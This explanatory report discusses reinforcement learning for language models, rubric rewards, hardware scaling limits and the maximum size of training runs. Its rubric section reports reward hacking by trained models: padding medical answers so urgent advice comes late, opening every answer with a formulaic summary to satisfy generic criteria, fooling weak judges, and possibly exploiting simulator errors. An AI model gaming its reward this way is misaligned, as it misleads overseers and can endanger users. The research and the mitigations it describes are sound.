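Lucky guesses make pass@k hard to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some correct answers. In one set of 25 hard problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead counts an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, and argues that the training promotes correct reasoning.

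Later results vary by task. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematical training lowered Qwen's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 90% to 83% but raised it on AIME 2025 from 77% to 83%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. The gain was larger on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, from 34% to 51%. In the Guru study, training also widened the range of logic puzzles that the models could solve, and the larger of the study's models scored higher than its base model on AIME at every number of attempts tested.

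The gains are clearest on tasks with many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) report that when agents use tools over several turns, the trained agent's lead over the base model grows with more attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that the trained model stays ahead of the base model.

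Greater reliability alone could produce this result, because errors add up over many steps, such as the mouse clicks in computer use. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time has only a 22% chance of finishing the task at least once in 256 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes the task in 35% of attempts, even though it has learned no new step.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematical training reduced the average number of distinct strategies in a model's solutions from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because if the base model uses a strategy 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that it won't appear in 16 attempts. The researchers also prove that shifting probability among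 existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems that a model solves, so a higher pass@k doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

If reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, these may be most likely to come from combining skills the models already have. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models had to combine facts they had memorized with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught them to do so in new cases, but only if they had already mastered each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that models need to practise tasks that combine skills as well as practising the skills separately.

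A rise from 2% to 90% is a real improvement for someone who asks a question once, whether or not the ability is new. The dispute matters more in domains where the base model almost never succeeds, because training then has almost nothing to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving a model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256, but a developer at the frontier may not have a better teacher available.

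### Where the gains level off

Reinforcement learning in a single domain also has diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics chip, to measure them. They describe the results with the formula

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the training compute and R_C is the success rate it produces. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is.

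In an invented example, R₀ is 21%, A is 61%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The success rate is then 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 8,000, 59% after 32,000 and 60% after 128,000. The last fourfold increase in compute adds less than two percentage points.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run that combined mathematics and programming produced a predictable curve for each subject.

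The ceiling in mathematics depends on the model and training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one method from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, although progress was slower at first. A larger model beat the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. The researchers measured success on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve provides little evidence about other subjects.

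Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested subjects outside the training domain. They fitted curves to results from the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for programming and planning were less reliable. A developer can therefore forecast performance more reliably in the domain it trains on than in others.

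### Rewards without an exact check

A *rubric* replaces the exact check with a list of criteria, such as "asks about allergies" or "recommends urgent care". A language model marks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The survey also cites work in which combining exact checks with rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

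Adding up rubric scores lets a model make up for a serious omission with many minor points. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of eight pieces of general advice. An answer that gives all the general advice but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 8, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 5.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical consultations. As training continued, the model's answers covered more of the rubric but became less appropriate, by doctors' criteria, than the untrained model's. In one example, the advice to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters. The paper's remedy is to group the criteria into a few broader dimensions, so that minor advice can't outweigh an essential decision.

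A better judge helps only partly, because the rubric can still leave out important faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge that supplies the reward with three other judges, all leading models that took no part in the training. When the training judge was weak, much of the apparent improvement in medicine and science disappeared once the other judges applied the same rubric. Stronger training judges reduced this problem. However, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the original.

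*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes how a model can satisfy a generic criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the content. To prevent this, it leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead has the model learn reasoning from examples of good answers, without any check.

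Developers can also buy training environments from specialist companies. An environment might be a working copy of an accounting program with invented invoices and a set of tasks. When the AI finishes a task, a script checks whether the right payments appear in the ledger. This makes some office work checkable, but only the part that leaves a trace the script can inspect. A script can more easily confirm that an email was sent than judge whether it was tactful. Buyers seldom publish before-and-after results, so outsiders can't easily tell how much skill carries over to real offices.

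The evidence for these methods is mixed. The reward model of Yin and colleagues clearly improved conversation, according to AI judges, but the medical rubrics made answers worse. A substitute for an exact check is useful only while a higher reward still means better work, and developers need an independent measure to notice when it no longer does.

### How long feedback takes

Even a perfect check is of little use for training if it is too slow. Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran 200 training steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. The table shows how long a program, a person or a laboratory would take to check them all, working around the clock on one attempt at a time. It excludes the time the model needs to write the attempts.

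| Time per check | Checks per grader in a year | 1.6 million checks, one grader | 1.6 million checks, 8,192 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31.5 million | 19 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 187 years | 8 days |
| 6 weeks | 8 or 9 | 189,000 years | 23 years |

The last column assumes one grader for every attempt in a step, so all 8,192 checks run at once. This makes hour-long checks practical, but 200 steps with six-week checks still take 23 years. More laboratories can't shorten this, because each step uses the model that the previous step produced. At $100 per experiment, the 1.6 million experiments would also cost about $164 million.

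Smaller training runs reduce the delay. Yin and colleagues got their results from 60 steps and about 61,000 attempts, in roughly three hours of training. If each step had to wait six weeks for its attempts to be checked, that run would take almost seven years. Developers could use fewer steps with more attempts in each, or keep training while older results come in, but the model would then learn from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

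A simulator that predicts the result of a six-week experiment in an hour allows about 1,000 times as many attempts per grader. But the model may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suppose 1% of proposed chemicals work, and the simulator approves all of those and 5% of the rest. Only about 17% of the approved chemicals would work, so the model would mostly be rewarded for failures. A laboratory could test the approved chemicals and use the results to correct the simulator, but each correction would again take six weeks.

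## What does the slowing of processor speed limit?

The slowdown in processor speed gains limits how fast a computer can complete steps that must happen one after another, such as producing the words of an answer. The computing power used to train AI has kept growing because newer chips do far more operations at once and developers buy many more chips. But most of that growth now depends on spending, which can't keep rising this quickly forever.

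### Four trends in computing

"Moore's law" properly refers to only one of at least four trends in computer improvement, though people often use the phrase for any of them. Thorstad's objection that hardware gains are slowing applies to some of these trends much more than to others.

*Moore's law* is about the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double about every two years. *Clock speed* is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, which time its basic steps. *Koomey's law* is about the number of operations a computer can do with one joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. *Price-performance* is the number of operations per second a dollar of hardware provides.

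| Trend | Earlier rate | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every 2 years | Slightly slower since about 2010 |
| Clock speed | Rose quickly from the mid-1980s to 2004 | Almost flat |
| Operations per joule | Doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 | Doubles about every 2.7 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | (data begin in 2023) | Doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 |

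The energy figures come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), and the price figure comes from Epoch AI. Koomey's law has slowed from a doubling of energy efficiency every 1.5 years to one every 2.7 years, which cuts the gain over a decade from about 100-fold to 13-fold.

NVIDIA's latest AI chip keeps pace with Moore's law only by combining two pieces of silicon. The company's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its 2026 chip, Rubin, has 336 billion across the two pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The total has risen fourfold in four years, as Moore predicted, but each piece has only about twice as many transistors as the H100. Transistors also stopped getting cheaper in 2011, according to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*.

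### Why clock speeds stalled

The power that a circuit uses for switching is roughly

P = CV²f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it needs per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed.

Under *Dennard scaling*, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974, chips got faster and denser without getting hotter. Engineers shrank each transistor and lowered its voltage in the same proportion. If its dimensions and voltage fall by 30%, its capacitance also falls by 30%, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching speed, so it falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

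Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To work at a lower supply voltage, it also has to switch on at a lower voltage, which increases the leakage exponentially. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor needs a 60-millivolt change to alter its current tenfold, so lowering its switching point by 120 millivolts multiplies its leakage by 100.

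The table shows what another 30% shrink does with and without a lower voltage.

| Voltage | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Heat per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 30% | Rises by 40% | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Unchanged | Rises by 40% | × 1 | × 2 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | × 0.7 | × 1.4 |

Manufacturers stopped pursuing faster clock speeds. Markov (2014) recounts in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor (4 billion cycles per second) in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry had forecast 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Heat is a problem even at a constant clock speed, as the last row of the table shows, so designers also have to leave parts of a chip idle or run them slowly.

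Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Suppose two cores each run at half the speed of one fast core and at 80% of its voltage. Together they do as many operations per second as the fast core but use only 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 64% of the power. This helps only if the work can be split between them.

### How AI chips got faster anyway

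The work of a neural network is unusually easy to divide. Most of it is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do many of these multiplications at the same time because they don't depend on one another. The H100's clock runs at 1.83 GHz, less than half the speed of Intel's cancelled processor, but the chip does up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 540,000 per clock cycle.

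AI chips also gained speed from lower *precision*, or using fewer bits for each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Using fewer bits means more rounding, but networks can tolerate a surprising amount of it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth as many transistors as a 16-bit one. Smaller numbers also take up less memory and are quicker to move.

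NVIDIA gives Rubin's speed as 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 35 quadrillion at 4 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is about four times as fast as the H100, which is no more than would be expected from a chip with four times as many transistors. Going from 16 bits to 4 further multiplies its speed by almost nine.

That second factor is hard to repeat. Engineers can halve the precision only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and each halving makes accurate training harder. Headline figures can also overstate the gain in speed. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports five times the performance of the previous generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA's specification labels the 50 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) as "sparse", which means the chip reaches that speed only when it can skip some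 multiplications by zero. Without such skipping, Rubin's 4-bit speed is 2.6 to 3.9 times that of the Blackwell chips.

### What more processors can't speed up

Parallel hardware helps only with the parts of a job that can run at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the remaining parts matter. If a share s of the work is serial, meaning that its steps have to run in order, then N processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

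S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

This is *Amdahl's law*. With 5% serial work, the results are:

| Processors | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 20 |

If 5% of a job must run serially, the first 100 processors make the job almost 17 times faster, and the next 900 add less than three to that speed-up. The serial part takes as long as before however many processors there are, so the speed-up never exceeds 1/0.05 = 20.

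The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that has to wait for something else. Suppose it spends nine minutes of a ten-minute programming task writing code and one minute running tests on an ordinary computer. An AI chip that lets it write ten times faster reduces the total to 1.9 minutes, but no AI chip can get it below one minute.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed. John Gustafson noted in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If only the parallel part grows, 1,000 processors can do about 950 times as much work in the time that one processor needs for the original job. AI developers have likewise used additional chips mainly to train larger models on more text, rather than to train the same model faster. This is why stalled clock speeds did little to slow the growth of training compute.

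The distance between processors sets another limit. During one cycle of the H100's clock, light travels 16 centimetres in a vacuum, and signals in wires are slower. Markov singles out a 1988 result by Fisher as one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing. It implies that a calculation that takes T steps on one processor takes at least about T^(1/4) steps on any number of processors in three-dimensional space. For a calculation of 10²⁴ steps, that is about a million steps. But a million cycles of the H100's clock last less than a thousandth of a second, so this limit is very loose for a training run of several months.

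### Why generating text depends on memory speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which sits outside the part that does the arithmetic. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

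One Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's specification. Tom's Hardware gives an earlier bandwidth figure of 22 terabytes per second. If a model has 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each, the chip must read all 100 gigabytes to generate each token. At NVIDIA's figure, one user can therefore receive at most 19,200/100 = 192 tokens per second.

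Rubin can do the arithmetic for many more tokens than this. A token takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion, so the chip's 17.5 quadrillion operations per second would be enough for 87,500 tokens per second. Providers use this capacity by serving many people at once. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token of several hundred answers. This makes each answer cheaper but no faster.

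SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the specifications of a Blackwell chip and notes that memory bandwidth is usually the constraint when language models generate text. The table compares the two chips on the same 100-billion-parameter model.

| | B200 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4-fold |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 80 | 192 | 2.4-fold |
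| 8-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | 4.5 | 17.5 | 3.9-fold |
| Most tokens per second for all users together | 22,500 | 87,500 | 3.9-fold |

The new chip improves service for many users at once more than for a single user. Real speeds are lower than both limits. For each user, the chip also has to read a cache of data about the text so far. If that cache is 20 gigabytes, the limit for one user falls from 192 tokens per second to 160.

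Developers can raise the limit by having the chip read fewer bytes for each token. Storing the same model at 4 bits doubles the limit to 384 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro also reads fewer bytes, because it uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token. At 4 bits, those parameters take up 24.5 gigabytes, which would allow 784 tokens per second on a single Rubin chip, but the whole model needs the memory of at least three chips. Dividing the weights among more chips raises their combined bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, which takes time.

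This limit affects some domains much more than others. Someone who wants a contract summarized can wait a minute. A robot that makes ten decisions per second, with 100 tokens of reasoning for each, would need 1,000 tokens per second. That is five times as many as one Rubin chip can provide with the 100-billion-parameter model. Its developer would have to use a smaller model or less reasoning, even if the larger model made better decisions.

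Asterisk's essay, written soon after GPT-4 appeared, predicted that memory would limit training too. Over 20 years, according to the essay, memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold and operations per second 90,000-fold. In one of its scenarios, training compute could therefore grow only threefold by 2030, but it has grown about fivefold every year. Training avoids most of the problem because the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can read a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

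### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. To compare the two, we can write training compute as a product:

compute = spending on chips × performance per dollar × length of run × share of peak speed achieved.

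Since 5/1.49 ≈ 3.4, the other three factors (spending on chips, the length of runs and the share of peak speed achieved) must together have grown about 3.4-fold a year. Asterisk puts the share of peak speed achieved at 30% to 75%, so that share can't grow this fast for years. Most of the growth must come from spending and longer runs. If runs got 20% longer each year and the share stayed the same, spending on chips would have to grow 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which fits well, although both calculations probably rely on similar chip prices.

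The division assumes that a price trend from 2023 to 2025 can be combined with a compute trend that began in 2020, and that frontier developers buy the average AI chip. The price trend is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, so the remaining factor could be anywhere from 3.7 to 3.0.

Numerical precision matters more, because Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore shows no improvement. If developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over two years, they would gain a factor of about 1.4 a year that the 49% leaves out. Higher spending and longer runs would then account for only a factor of 2.4 a year.

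Price-performance also depends partly on business decisions. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, but this comparison uses what Google pays to have its chips made and what NVIDIA charges, which includes a large profit. If NVIDIA cut its price, performance per dollar would rise without any improvement in technology.

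If developers stopped increasing their spending and the length of their training runs, their training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. The table shows how much longer various increases in compute would then take. It includes the increases needed to halve the loss on humanities and STEM questions, based on the exponents that Held and colleagues found in small models.

| Increase in compute | At fivefold a year | At 49% a year |
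|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 110-fold (halves humanities loss) | 2.9 years | 11.8 years |
| 1,200-fold (halves STEM loss) | 4.4 years | 17.8 years |

Those exponents may not hold for large models, and better algorithms could shorten the waits. Still, the table suggests that with slower hardware growth, both subjects would keep improving, but the difference in waiting time between them would grow from a year and a half to six years.

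### How much efficiency is physically left

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that a conventional chip needs. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, *Landauer's limit* is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is thus enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

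The number of operations this limit allows per joule depends on how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplication requires at least 30 transistors to switch. If each switch erased one bit at Landauer's limit, a joule would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ 4-bit multiplications. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry, so a joule would be enough for about 7 × 10¹⁷ of them. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which makes it about 500,000 times less efficient than this ideal.

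Conventional chips can't get anywhere near it. Random heat motion would flip a switch that used so little energy, so a reliable transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Chips also spend energy on charging the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues add the two costs:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V².

Q is the energy per transistor switch, N is the number of switches per operation, and V is again the voltage. The researchers assume that each switch also charges one wire of length L and capacitance c per metre. Nobody knows how far engineers can improve these quantities, so the researchers gave each a range. The last column shows the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

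| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

With the middle values, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. When the researchers drew random values from all the ranges, the typical result was about half as high, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in many draws the transistors used much more energy than the wires, or the reverse. Dividing this typical result by 16 for 16-bit numbers gives about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

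In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold. This range extends a little less than one standard deviation either side of their central estimate, so even if their model is right, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside it.

Some of the estimate's assumptions are generous. It mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic circuits, although data also has to come from memory. By the paper's rough figures, reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a whole 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as more than 500 operations. Applications that reuse each number only a few times, such as generating text for a single user, will hit their limit much sooner. The estimate also leaves out chips that compute with light,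 with analogue signals or inside the memory itself, any of which might do better.

Later chips are only slightly closer to the estimated efficiency limit for 16-bit operations. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists a later Blackwell chip at 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,200 watts, or 1.9 × 10¹² operations per joule. That is a third more efficient than the H100, but the central estimate of the limit is still about 155 times higher. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips would reach that estimate in about 20 years.

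At 4 bits, the B300 does 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule. A user who can switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers gains far more than the chip's designers achieved at constant precision. The remaining room for improvement is about 420-fold at 4 bits, more than at 16 bits, because the B300 is only six times as fast at 4 bits, rather than the 16 times that the square rule suggests. The 420-fold estimate depends heavily on that rule.

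Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip at their central estimate of the efficiency limit could do about 10³⁵ operations with as much energy as the world used in 2021. That is billions of times as many as GPT-4's training took. The efficiency limit will therefore matter first by limiting how cheap computing can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if chips became free, computing at the H100's efficiency would become only about 11 times cheaper, because the electricity bill would remain.

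### Limits that engineers have got around

Markov warns that such limits can be misleading. A classical formula in optics implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used this light to make several generations of much smaller transistors, by distorting the printing pattern so that the blurred image came out right. Other limits are correct but too distant to matter. By two estimates from basic physics, Moore's law could last another 150 or 600 years, compared with 10 to 20 in the industry's own roadmap. Markov thinks engineers who approach a limit should examine its assumptions to see how they might get around it.

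Applying Landauer's limit to all computing assumes that computing has to erase information. An AND gate has two inputs and gives 1 only if both are 1. If its output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, so information has been lost. If all input pairs are equally likely, this loss releases at least 0.82 kT of heat per use. A gate that kept its inputs alongside the result would lose no information and have no such minimum. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues explain in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that *reversible computing*, which uses only operations that lose no information, can still carry out any computation. It needs extra steps or memory because the machine has to keep or undo its intermediate results.

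They also show that an irreversible device can need very little energy if it rarely erases anything. Their example is an artificial synapse that receives something to learn in 1% of steps, and the data has changed since last time in only 1% of those. The synapse needs at least 0.0006 kT of energy per step, less than a thousandth of the AND gate's minimum. This calculation is for an idealized magnetic device and gives little indication of how much energy a working chip would use.

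Markov is sceptical about reversible hardware. Researchers have built superconducting circuits that use less energy than Landauer's limit, but the circuits work at about 4 kelvins and don't seem to scale up. He also estimates that ordinary chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them. If reversible logic eliminated every other loss and left this one unchanged, total energy use would fall by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3, by Amdahl's law applied to energy instead of time.

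Reversible circuits could in principle recover the energy in the wires too, but Ho and colleagues expect this to require a substantial redesign of chips. Such circuits have to move electric charge gradually to waste little energy, which slows each step. A reversible computer might therefore do much more work per joule across many parallel tasks but take longer to finish any single chain of reasoning.

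## How large can a training run get before data movement, power, money or time stops it?

Training runs can probably grow about 20-fold from the largest publicly known one, to roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, before chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An existing data centre could almost manage such a run in three months. Growing another 20-fold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, depends more on electricity, construction and money, and would probably take until about 2030.

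The size of a run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × duration.

*Utilization* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. Suppose a developer has 200,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, comes to

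200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* uses almost the same figures and gives an outsider's guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos.

The formula can also be used to estimate utilization from a finished run. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. The run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that the chips averaged about 39% of their peak 16-bit speed.

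### How chips share the work

During training, a model processes a *batch* of text, often several million tokens. The chips calculate the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjust the weights. Each batch uses the weights updated after the previous one, so batches have to run one after another. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses four ways to divide the work within a batch. Developers usually combine them.

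| Method | What each group of chips holds | What the groups exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer's weights | Partial results, at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results passed from one group of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens on their way to an expert |

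Data parallelism is the simplest example of why communication becomes a problem. To add up the gradients from many copies of the model, each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes per number, that is about 400 gigabytes per batch. If the developer splits the same batch among twice as many copies, each one processes half as much text but still receives about 400 gigabytes.

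Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line, so the later groups of chips sit idle until the first results reach them. With p groups of layers and a batch cut into m portions, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For 8 groups, that is 47% with 8 portions and 11% with 56, but the chips have to read their weights from memory for each of the smaller portions. A newer schedule postpones some calculations to fill the gaps and needs only 15 portions for 8 groups.

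Cutting the work into smaller pieces always means moving more data for each calculation. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, but the chip has to move only about 3n² numbers. Halving n cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers can run at full speed on tables of about 900 × 900. With 450 × 450 tables, it can reach at most half that speed, because its memory can't supply numbers fast enough. Networks between chips are slower than a chip's own memory, so pieces that depend on the network have to be much larger.

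### Where utilization falls

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among a given number of chips. For a three-month run, they looked for the size at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. With H100s, that size is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for an ordinary model and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model. The table shows how better connections would change the figure for an ordinary model.

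| H100 system | Utilization starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| Standard: fast links within each eight-chip machine, a slower network between machines | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same with all delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Fast links between machines are already on sale, and the researchers estimate they would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. At that size the main problem is *latency*, the delay before even a small result arrives. Buying more equipment adds bandwidth but doesn't shorten this delay.

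The researchers allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the exchange that goes with it. Their typical model has 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two multiplications as the text passes forward through the model and, in the fastest schedule, two more steps as the gradient passes back. The largest possible three-month run then follows in five steps:

1. One batch takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, even with unlimited chips.
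2. Ninety days are long enough for about 2.2 billion batches.
3. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. The Chinchilla scaling law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model can have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. At six operations per parameter and token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

This limit varies with the inverse square of the latency, so halving the latency would quadruple the limit. The researchers consider such estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Some of their simplifications are also optimistic. In their simulation, chips never fail, every expert gets an equal share of the tokens, and the smaller operations inside a model take no time.

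Newer chips don't automatically raise the threshold. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a slightly higher one, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 machine does about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100 machine, but its network and memory are only about twice as fast, so its chips spend more time waiting for data. In the paper's formula for bandwidth, making arithmetic, memory and network all four times faster raises the threshold 16-fold. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks connect 72 chips with fast links, up from eight, which moves real systems towards the third row of the table, but the delays remain.

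### Larger batches and shallower models

The biggest gains could come from changing how models train. A larger batch gives more chips something to do at once and reduces the number of batches that have to run in order. It also gives a more accurate gradient, in the same way that a larger sample makes a poll more accurate, but the benefit levels off. A common approximation for the progress from one batch is

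progress = maximum progress / (1 + b_noise/b),

where b is the batch size and b_noise is the size at which progress reaches half of its maximum. Increasing the batch from b_noise to ten times b_noise raises progress from 50% to 91% of the maximum, so ten times the computation brings less than twice the progress.

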